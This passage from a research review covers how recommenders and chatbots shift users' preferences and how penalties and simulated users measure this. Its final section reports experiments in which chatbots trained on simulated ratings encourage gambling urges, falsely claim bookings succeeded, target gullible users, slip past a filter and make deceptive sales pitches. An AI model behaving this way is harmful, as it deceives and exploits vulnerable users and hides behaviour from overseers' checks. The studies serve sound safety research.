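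All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by a similar amount compared with ordinary selection, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed about as fast. Training time increased by less than 15 per cent. Context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

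This is good evidence that selection had favoured recommenders that changed their users, because the experimenters altered the selection score and left the users' dynamics unchanged. It is also a more direct test than Krueger and colleagues' comparison of recommenders at equal accuracy.

Users' interests still drifted under all three versions, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. Exposure always raises interest in this environment, so an accurate recommender narrows users' interests by repeatedly showing each user type the same topic, whether or not it has an incentive to narrow them.

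Removing an incentive therefore makes users safe only if they are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. The simulation can't support this hypothesis, because its users are unstable by design. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem, although one bad example is enough to prove it unstable. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a broader term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not it gains by doing so.

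Leftover influence can even look deliberate. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, discuss a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive sword. The losers conclude that they need the sword and buy it. A designer could reward the matching algorithm for the purchases players would have made with their original opinion of the sword. But a match also teaches players about the game, and the reward still counts purchases that result from this knowledge. If knowledge and opinion tend to change together, the algorithm may learn to act as though it were manipulating opinion. Something similar could happen in the news environment, where the score ignores changes in interests but the recommender can still benefit from loyalty. Repeatedly showing users their favourite topic both increases their loyalty and narrows their interests.

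### Why a platform cannot run the same calculation

A path-specific reward combines what a user saw under one history of recommendations with what she would have come to want under another. No real user lives through both. Randomised experiments often get round this kind of problem by comparing group averages, but averages are not enough to calculate this reward.

Suppose a site shows each new reader one of two first stories, outrage or local news, and half of the readers click whichever story they get. Those who click receive a follow-up story and acquire a taste for the site's news. A reader clicks the follow-up only if she has that taste. So in both groups, half of the readers click twice and the other half never click.

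To score the outrage story with local news as the baseline, the designer needs to know how many readers would receive the follow-up after the outrage story and would also have acquired the taste after the local one. This is half of all readers if the same people click on either story, but none if one half would click only on outrage and the other half only on local news. No trial, however large, can distinguish these cases, because each reader sees only one first story.

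Statisticians call the first click in this example a "recanting witness". It affects the second click both directly, by triggering the follow-up, and through the reader's taste. The calculation has to use the first click's value under the outrage story on one path and its value under local news on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) sets out the general rule, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005: when a causal graph has no hidden variables, the data identify a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues find such witnesses in their diagram of a recommender once it covers more than one time step. Identification is even harder for real recommenders because the preferences themselves are hidden.

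Extra assumptions can fill the gap. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes the common assumption that what happens to a person under one treatment is statistically independent of what would have happened under the other. In the example, the answer would then be a quarter of readers. But no experiment on the first story could check the assumption, and it looks doubtful here, because people who click on one story are probably more likely to click on another.

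In a simulator, the programmer's code determines the answer. The program can run the same user twice, once with each story, and combine the taste from one run with the clicks from the other. The result depends on how the code uses random numbers. If it uses the same random draw for both stories, the same readers will click on both and the answer is a half. If it uses a separate draw for each story, the answer is a quarter. Both simulators would fit a platform's records equally well, but they would give an agent different rewards for the same recommendation.

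## Learning user dynamics from data and scoring the change

In nearly every simulation described so far, the experimenter wrote the rule for how users change. A platform doesn't know this rule for its real users and has only records of what it showed them and what they chose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed learning the rule from such records. A designer could then forecast how a new recommender would change users before deploying it, and penalise it during training for changes that look suspicious. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

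### From logged choices to forecasts

The method starts with the slates that many past users saw and the items they chose. A neural network reads one user's history up to some step and outputs a belief about her next preferences, which gives a probability to each possible taste. (The network is a transformer, the design that also underlies large language models.) It can't learn preferences from examples, because no log contains them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore assume a choice model. Averaging its choice probabilities over the belief gives a prediction that they can check against the log:

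P(x | history, slate) = Σ_u P(x | u, slate) × P(u | history).

Suppose the network gives a user a 70 per cent chance of preferring sport and a 30 per cent chance of preferring politics, and in the choice model people pick the story they prefer 73 per cent of the time. The predicted probability that she picks the sport story is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.59. If users with histories like hers pick sport more often than that, training raises the estimated probability that she prefers sport.

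The trained network can then stand in for users under a policy that nobody has tried:

1. The network reads a real user's history and produces a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened, and returns to step 1.

Many such runs, averaged, give a forecast of her preferences at any later step.

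These forecasts start from users' current preferences, which the platform may already have changed. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third uses that estimate to predict how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty requires both estimates because it compares the user's preferences with those she would otherwise have developed.

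### The simulated test

The users in the experiment are those described earlier who adapt their tastes to the feed they expect. Their tastes start at around 130 degrees on the circle of tastes. An agent's strongest incentive is to move them to 270 degrees, where users choose most consistently, and it has a weaker incentive to move them to 80 degrees. Engagement is the match between the chosen item and the user's current taste, which a platform would have to estimate from the user's choices.

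Carroll, Dragan and colleagues generated 10,000 logged sessions of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half of the sessions, each slate concentrated on a randomly chosen part of the circle. In the other half, users saw an even mix of all content 80 per cent of the time and a random concentrated slate the rest of the time.

Logs like these contain few examples of sustained pressure in one direction. If the random slates were independent, five consecutive slates centred within 30 degrees of 270 would occur only about six times in the training data. The network therefore had to learn how a manipulative policy would affect users mainly from their reactions to scattered slates.

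The learned model predicted users' preferences well by most measures. Its predictions of a user's next preference were almost as good as exact calculations using the true rule. Its forecast of how 1,000 users' preferences would change under a purely random recommender also looked much like what happened.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The discount rate was 0.99 for the long-horizon agents and 0 for the myopic ones. To speed up training, they gave the recommenders running estimates of the user's initial and current preferences, and of how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations. They note that these estimates do not change which policy is best. But the estimates probably make that policy easier to find, so the experiment is weak evidence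 about whether an agent could learn to manipulate these users from clicks alone.

### Scoring the items a user picks

Ordinary engagement metrics don't measure preference change, so a system that completely overwrote someone's tastes would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list some "safe shifts", meaning preference changes they are prepared to trust, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate, without trying to define a bad change.

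The cruder of the two safe shifts is no change at all. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how a user's preferences would develop if she knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so a random recommender serves as a substitute.

Each item that a user picks then gets three scores: how well it matches her present taste, her initial taste, and the taste she would have had by now under random recommendations. For example, suppose a user started at 130 degrees, would have drifted to 80, and is now at 270 because of the recommender. An item at 270 degrees scores 1, −0.77 and −0.98, a total of −0.75. An item at 130 degrees scores −0.77, 1 and 0.64, a total of 0.87. She now much prefers the first item, but the second has the higher combined score.

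Let E, I and N be the totals of the three scores over a session. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues define the distance from initial preferences as E − I and the distance from natural preferences as E − N. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the agent maximises

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N.

If both weights are a third, this is a third of E + I + N. The three scores had equal weight in the experiments, so the penalised agent's objective was to maximise their sum.

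### What the penalty achieved

The first set of agents trained directly on the simulated users, with the scores computed from the true rule:

| Agent | Present taste (engagement) | Initial taste | Natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

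Without a penalty, the RL agent moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic agent did the same to a lesser degree. The RL agent got the most engagement, but the same items would have given its users no net value if they had kept their original tastes.

The penalised RL agent has by far the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so the high score shows that the training worked without showing that users were better off. The plots of users' preferences provide some separate evidence, since preferences stayed closer to their starting points and to their natural course under the penalised agent.

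The ranking also doesn't depend much on weighting the scores equally. The penalised RL agent still beats the unpenalised one if the initial and natural scores each count for only a fifth as much as engagement. The plain myopic agent beats unpenalised RL only if they each count for at least a little over a third as much as engagement.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the penalised RL agent's loss of engagement as slight. Its engagement was only about 8 per cent lower than the plain myopic agent's, but it was 30 per cent lower than the unpenalised RL agent's, a loss that a company would be unlikely to consider slight. The penalised myopic agent had more engagement than either the penalised RL agent or the plain myopic one. This is possible because a myopic agent does not optimise total engagement, so changing its objective can raise the total by chance.

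The penalised RL agent's items suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their present ones (5.28). Its "distance" from initial preferences is therefore −0.93, although a real distance cannot be negative. The measure compares how well the items suit the user's initial and present tastes, not how far apart those tastes are. If a user's taste changed but the agent kept serving her initial one, the distance would be negative, and the agent would earn a bonus for items she no longer liked much.

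### When the learned users are wrong

A real platform would have to train its recommender on the learned users and compute the scores from them too. For agents trained in this way, the learned model's scores compare with the true ones as follows:

| Score | Unpenalised RL, true | Unpenalised RL, estimated | Penalised RL, true | Penalised RL, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
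| Initial taste | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Natural taste | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model scored the well-behaved agent accurately but gave the unpenalised, manipulative agent more than double its true score. Most of that error came from estimating how well the agent's items suited users' natural tastes, meaning the tastes they would have developed without the agent. The model estimated a good match, but users with those tastes would have disliked the items.

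The model made nearly the same error about the agent that trained on the true users, estimating its natural score at 2.05 when it was really −1.09. This suggests that the error didn't arise from the unpenalised agent learning to exploit the model's mistakes. It more likely came from the estimate of how users would otherwise have developed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found such estimates somewhat less accurate than their other predictions, probably because the network has to infer a user's initial state and then forecast her development under a policy unlike the one in the logs.

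The model still ranked each penalised agent above its unpenalised counterpart, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues regard as the important result. These rankings were fairly easy to get right, since the true sums differed by about 12 points for the agents trained on learned users and 10 for those trained on true ones. The error of 3.8 points is larger than the true difference of 3.4 between the plain myopic agent and the plain RL agent in the first table, so the model might rank two ordinary candidates the wrong way round. It did reverse the two penalised agents, giving 15.15 to the one trained on learned users and 14.87 to the one trained on true users, whose true scores were 15.52 and 16.05.

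### What choices leave open

The method also depends on the assumed choice model. Suppose a user picks sport stories over politics stories 73 per cent of the time in January and 98 per cent of the time in February. In the logit choice model, β measures how consistent her choices are. If β is 1 in both months, her preference for sport has become four times as strong. If β has risen from 1 to 4, her preference has not changed and she has only become more consistent. Her choices between sport and politics stories fit both explanations equally well, so they cannot show whether her preference shifted.

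This is a problem for the method because consistency is what makes 270 degrees attractive in the simulation. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β, it still predicted preferences reasonably well, though larger errors in β made the predictions worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, which a platform could notice in its own data. But this check doesn't work when two choice models fit the choices equally well.

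Even with the right choice model, different beliefs about preferences can produce the same predictions. A prediction that a user is equally likely to pick either of two stories is consistent with a belief that she is indifferent, but also with a belief that she strongly prefers one and is equally likely to prefer either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it a problem in practice. They had the network represent beliefs as a few bell-shaped curves on a circle, which suited users whose tastes were points on a circle, but nobody knows what shape would suit real tastes.

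They argue that assuming a choice model is almost unavoidable. Some algorithms learn both the choice model and how preferences change, but the standard one requires linear changes and a known number of hidden variables, neither of which is realistic for people. Earlier simulations assumed everything about how preferences change, so assuming only the choice model is an improvement. A designer could avoid assuming a choice model by forecasting behaviour and penalising changes in it, but would then no longer be measuring preferences.

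Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which RL would manipulate users. The experiment therefore tests whether their method can detect and reduce manipulation, not how often RL recommenders manipulate people. Real users may also change for reasons involving their beliefs about the world, and learning to predict those changes could take far more varied data.

### Real data

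Later researchers have used real data for parts of this problem. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used the simpler standard, initial preferences. They calculated what each user initially favoured, then collected training data, trained a recommender, let it interact with users, and measured how far users' choices departed from those initial preferences. They tested several recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real-world datasets. An algorithm could achieve a high click rate by getting users to choose more items they had not initially favoured, so a high rate did not necessarily mean that it understood their initial preferences better.

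That could be manipulation or discovery. A user who comes to love jazz through a recommendation counts against the recommender in the same way as one who develops a gambling habit. Zhu and colleagues also found that the training data affected the degree of manipulation, especially for more powerful algorithms. A test of an algorithm trained on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how the same algorithm behaves when trained on another.

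Classifying content as harmful or harmless avoids the need to judge preference changes themselves. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) look for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content, accounting for how recommendations change users' interests. In a film simulation initialised with real data, their policies did better than the alternatives on both measures. The approach works only if someone can say which items are harmful, and it ignores changes in preferences among harmless items.

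Logs can show that a user's preferences changed without showing the cause. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures change in Amazon reviews by how much the mix of product categories shifts between periods, how much a user's average rating varies, and how many items are new to the user. It calls preference change a dominant pattern of behaviour, but none of these measures separates the effect of recommendations from other causes, such as a new baby or a finished book series. Its "high drift" group also doesn't show how common large changes are, because the group is defined as the top quarter of users. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* describes a 2023 method that learns a causal graph of preferences from data, but the method mainly deals with external causes of change, not recommendations.

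*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder for people to change their preferences over time. It estimates how hard it is to leave a category, using only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender receives. Unlike Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' model, it can't forecast the effects of a recommender that Amazon has not tried.

### Bob, Diana and the choice of a standard

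Even if we could perfectly forecast a user's preferences, we would still have to choose which of them to use to evaluate the recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem using dynamic-reward Markov decision processes (DR-MDPs). An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, whereas a DR-MDP has a separate reward function R_θ for each "cognitive state" θ in the set Θ of states a person may be in. Its transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describes changes in both the person and the world.

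Their example of Bob, who hates conspiracy content until he has seen some, has two cognitive states:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Rating by Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Seeing the content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his original state when the AI does nothing. Each version of Bob also has a view about how the AI should treat the other. The original Bob would not want to see conspiracies even if he became a believer. Over ten steps, the totals are:

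| Whose ratings count | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that RL recommenders implicitly use the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent that maximises these moment-by-moment ratings has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

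A defender of this objective could say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that this requires adding up well-being over time and comparing how strongly two different selves feel, and philosophers dispute both. They also doubt that anyone could stop the selves from exaggerating to get their way. To outweigh the conspiracy theorist in this example, the original Bob would have to exaggerate by rating his first exposure below −800 over ten steps, or below −8,900 over a hundred, because his later self gives all the remaining ratings.

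Judging by initial preferences protects Bob, but it harms him if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts interacting with him. The AI would then keep showing him conspiracies and try to convert him again if he recovered by chance.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same ratings and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will welcome once she is energised. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might approve of a nudge for Diana. No rule based only on the ratings and transitions can treat the two cases differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept in principle that facts missing from the model could explain the difference, but think it would be very hard to record everything relevant for a system that handles hobbies, travel and politics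 all at once.

### Eight objectives

They compare eight objectives on several examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Another is the clickbait feed described earlier, which leaves its users disillusioned. The policies that seven of the objectives recommend are:

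| What the objective counts | Bob | Derek | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each step | Show conspiracies | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Final preferences | Show conspiracies | Make him a poet | News |
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural preferences | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Preferences at each step, but with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
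| Present step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until users are disillusioned |
| Every possible set of preferences, compared with doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The eighth objective uses whichever preferences the designer declares to be correct, so its results depend on that choice.

The row for natural preferences shows what can go wrong with the natural-shift penalty. Users who had never seen clickbait would still trust it, so clickbait keeps scoring well even after the real users are disillusioned. Derek's case is similar, since without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. In both cases the AI satisfies preferences the user no longer has. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe their sum of three scores as a way of hedging, and including present taste does give the real user some influence on the score.

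Only two objectives avoid a bad outcome in all three columns, and both do so by choosing the default action. The second of them is Carroll, Foote and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD. A policy qualifies if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person in state θ expects from the policy. Among the policies that qualify, ParetoUD picks one that no other improves on for some versions without making it worse for others.

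*Constructive Alignment* objects that in real situations ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also call this its main weakness. They respond that if no action is clearly good for every version of a person that might emerge, perhaps designers should reconsider whether to build the system. This response is harder to apply to a feed, which always has to show something. In the clickbait example, they treat the news that users upvote as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

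ParetoUD can also recommend influence that seems harmful. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his rating at the time falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries about water and still misses his target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

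### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that the natural-shift penalty has the right aim but a poor standard of comparison. Some people like how content changes them, and comparing them with users of a random feed can't show this. The paper argues that a designer needs to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences.

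People can have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. Ashton and Franklin also distinguish between the preferences people want to have in future, such as one author's wish to like mushrooms, and their preferences about how those changes happen. People usually welcome changes they make by learning or trying things, but tend to object when someone else deliberately changes them without permission.

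Meta-preferences could distinguish the two cases that DR-MDPs treat as identical. Tired Diana may well wish that she liked exercise, while the original Bob has no wish to enjoy conspiracy theories. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express meta-preferences directly, because its reward functions rate actions. They suggest extending these functions to rate moves from one cognitive state to another.

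Ashton and Franklin propose two ways of using meta-preferences. A recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, the user could say that this is wrong, and the system could ignore the clicks that led to the inference.

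Consent of this kind would depend on accurate forecasts of the sort that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to provide. Users relying on the team's learned model would have believed that the manipulative agent's items suited the people they would otherwise have become, when the opposite was true. Asking about single items would also miss most of the problem, since one story usually changes a person very little but a thousand similar ones may change her a lot. It would make more sense to ask people about a feed's likely effect over several months.

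Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences first, then change their preferences with their approval. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences, citing philosophical work on changing selves. However, they report no experiment and leave open how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences. *Constructive Alignment* adds that asking people about their preferences can change their answers.

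Another problem is whose meta-preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* treats them as constraints on what an AI may do to a person over time. One constraint limits conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another limits how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist's change would easily meet the second constraint, because he is glad that he changed. The framework also calls for limits on manipulation and for well-grounded beliefs, which it would need to protect Bob. It is a mathematical sketch, so nobody knows yet whether a recommender could satisfy all the constraints and still be useful.

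*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) distinguishes between preference changes that come from learning and genuine changes in values. If someone stops wanting a product because she has learned that it is unsafe, an AI can reasonably serve her better-informed preference. But if her values change, whether by drift or by choice, the new ones are no better informed than the old ones, so information alone can't settle which the AI should serve.

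Some people act on their preferences about change without being asked. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models "reactive" users, who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting too far. A user model that assumes people click according to their tastes would wrongly infer that these users aren't interested in the recommendations they ignore.

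## Language models as simulated users

Researchers use a second language model to play a chatbot's user, because the user has to read text and reply to it. A recommender only chooses items, so a few numbers and a rule for changing them are enough to simulate its users. Users played by a language model can respond to anything the chatbot writes, but nobody has specified how they change their minds, and studies from 2026 found that they often don't do so as people do.

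### A user made from a prompt

The experimenter starts with a written profile, which might give a name, an age, a job, a problem and some character traits. The experimenter then prompts the language model to respond as this person would.

1. The chatbot receives the user's opening message, sometimes with part of the profile.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. The language model playing the user reads the reply and rates it, for example from 1 to 10, or chooses between two replies.
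4. In longer conversations, it also writes the user's next message.
5. The learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind of reply that users rated highly.

When a language model simulates the user, the user's state is the text of the profile and the conversation so far. No separate rule determines how beliefs change, so the user changes only if the added text leads the model to answer or rate differently. An experimenter can read the whole state but has to run the model to find out what effect a message has, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation the effect of each item can be calculated in advance.

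### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and Carroll used this loop to test whether a chatbot trained on users' ratings would learn to manipulate them. They built four scenarios:

| Scenario | The user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling, and likes encouragement | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
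| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view in the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. Because of its safety training, almost none of its answers were problematic at first, apart from some in action advice. Llama also simulated the users, except in action advice, where Williams and Carroll found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

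The user model rates a reply by assigning a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the probability-weighted average. If it gives an 8 a 60 per cent chance and a 5 a 40 per cent chance, the reward is 6.8. Real platforms mostly collect thumbs up and thumbs down, which the models were bad at imitating. Williams and Carroll therefore counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply. They then had the updated chatbot talk to more users, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

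When every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Models from the Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. By design, the simulated users liked encouragement and disliked hearing about a failed booking, which gave the chatbot an incentive to behave this way. Still, a simple algorithm that explores only by sampling replies at random found the rewarded behaviour even though the chatbot's safety training discouraged it.

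### Picking out the susceptible users

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and Carroll therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward such encouragement, and others, who prefer sound advice. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

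A chatbot can raise its average rating by singling out gameable users. Suppose, for illustration, that these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate them 3 and 8. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, encouragement raises its average rating only when more than half of users are gameable. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can raise its average by encouraging just the gameable users, however few there are.

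The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful.

The chatbot targeted gameable users much less precisely when both kinds of user started with identical profiles and messages, so that it could identify gameable users only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. Williams and Carroll expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are, and a rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose a cue appears in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent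 of the rest. If half of all users are gameable, someone who shows the cue has a 79 per cent probability of being gameable. If only 2 per cent are, the probability is 7 per cent, and with the ratings above the chatbot would earn a higher average rating by giving this person honest advice.

The 2 per cent result therefore depends on profiles that make the susceptible users easy to recognise. A real chatbot that remembers months of conversation might have equally clear cues, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

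### Filters, safety data and standard tests

Williams and Carroll tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot instead learned a subtler tactic that the filter missed, which was to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became consistently harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained.

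Scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often stayed the same after training, even though the models' behaviour had changed. For the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users, scores matched the original model's. The benchmarks contain few messages from people who resemble the targeted users, so the behaviour has little chance to appear. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the problem, which could give a developer false confidence.

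A language model that read the chatbot's conversations with the training users could identify the open encouragement in therapy talk but often missed the subtler tactics in booking assistance and action advice. Only the developer has those conversations, so outsiders could not run this check.

Williams and Carroll also let the trained chatbot write private notes before answering. In these notes, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. It is hard to know how much this reveals about the chatbot's motives, because such notes need not reflect what produces a reply.

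### Selling to film characters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained chatbots to compete for an audience's approval in three simulated markets. The chatbots wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 people, using profiles of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

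For each product, candidate or article, the chatbot wrote two messages, and each audience member chose one. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the chatbot to reproduce the message that the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

El and Zou then compared the trained chatbots with the originals on 1,024 new items in each market. A gain of 5 points means that the audience chose the trained chatbot's message 55 per cent of the time. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception. These are the results for text feedback:

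| Market and model | Gain in approval (points) | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

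The trade-off is less neat than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes from Llama with a rise in disinformation from Qwen. The percentages are also relative to very low starting points, so the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra deceptive pitches in a thousand.

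The extra deceptive pitches were too few to explain why the audience came to prefer Llama's pitches. Even if each one had turned a certain loss into a unanimous win, together they would have accounted for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. On social media, deception could account for more of Qwen's gain, but at most 3.1 of its 7.5 points. Most of the increase in approval must have come from something else, so deception looks more like a by-product of the training than the main way the models won approval.

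"Deception" also covers some small errors. In the election and social media settings, a message counted as deceptive if it contained figures that were not in the source. One post failed because it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The harms a chatbot learns therefore depend partly on how its simulated audience is described.

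People also judged sales pitches by one trained chatbot, Llama. They preferred its new pitches to its original ones in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), which is close to the simulated result. The significance test treats these choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. The result is good evidence that the new pitches' appeal to simulated users carried over to people, but it does not show whether people liked the deceptive ones. Real customers can also look up a product or return it, while the simulated ones saw only the pitch.

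### Approval for a moment

Neither of these studies models a lasting change of belief. In *Moloch's Bargain*, each audience member makes one choice at a time, and their profile stays the same from one choice to the next. Williams and Carroll call their finding "feedback gaming" and explicitly avoid the word "tampering", because the chatbot exploits weaknesses in how users already give feedback, without changing what they want.

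Action advice comes closest to tampering. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user tries the harmful activity. Users who try it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings in the same conversation. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user does, although nothing carries over to the next conversation. Williams and Carroll admit that rewarding harmful choices so reliably is unrealistic.

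The experiments also included conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and the chatbots were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two turns. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would try to change a user's beliefs over many turns to earn later reward.

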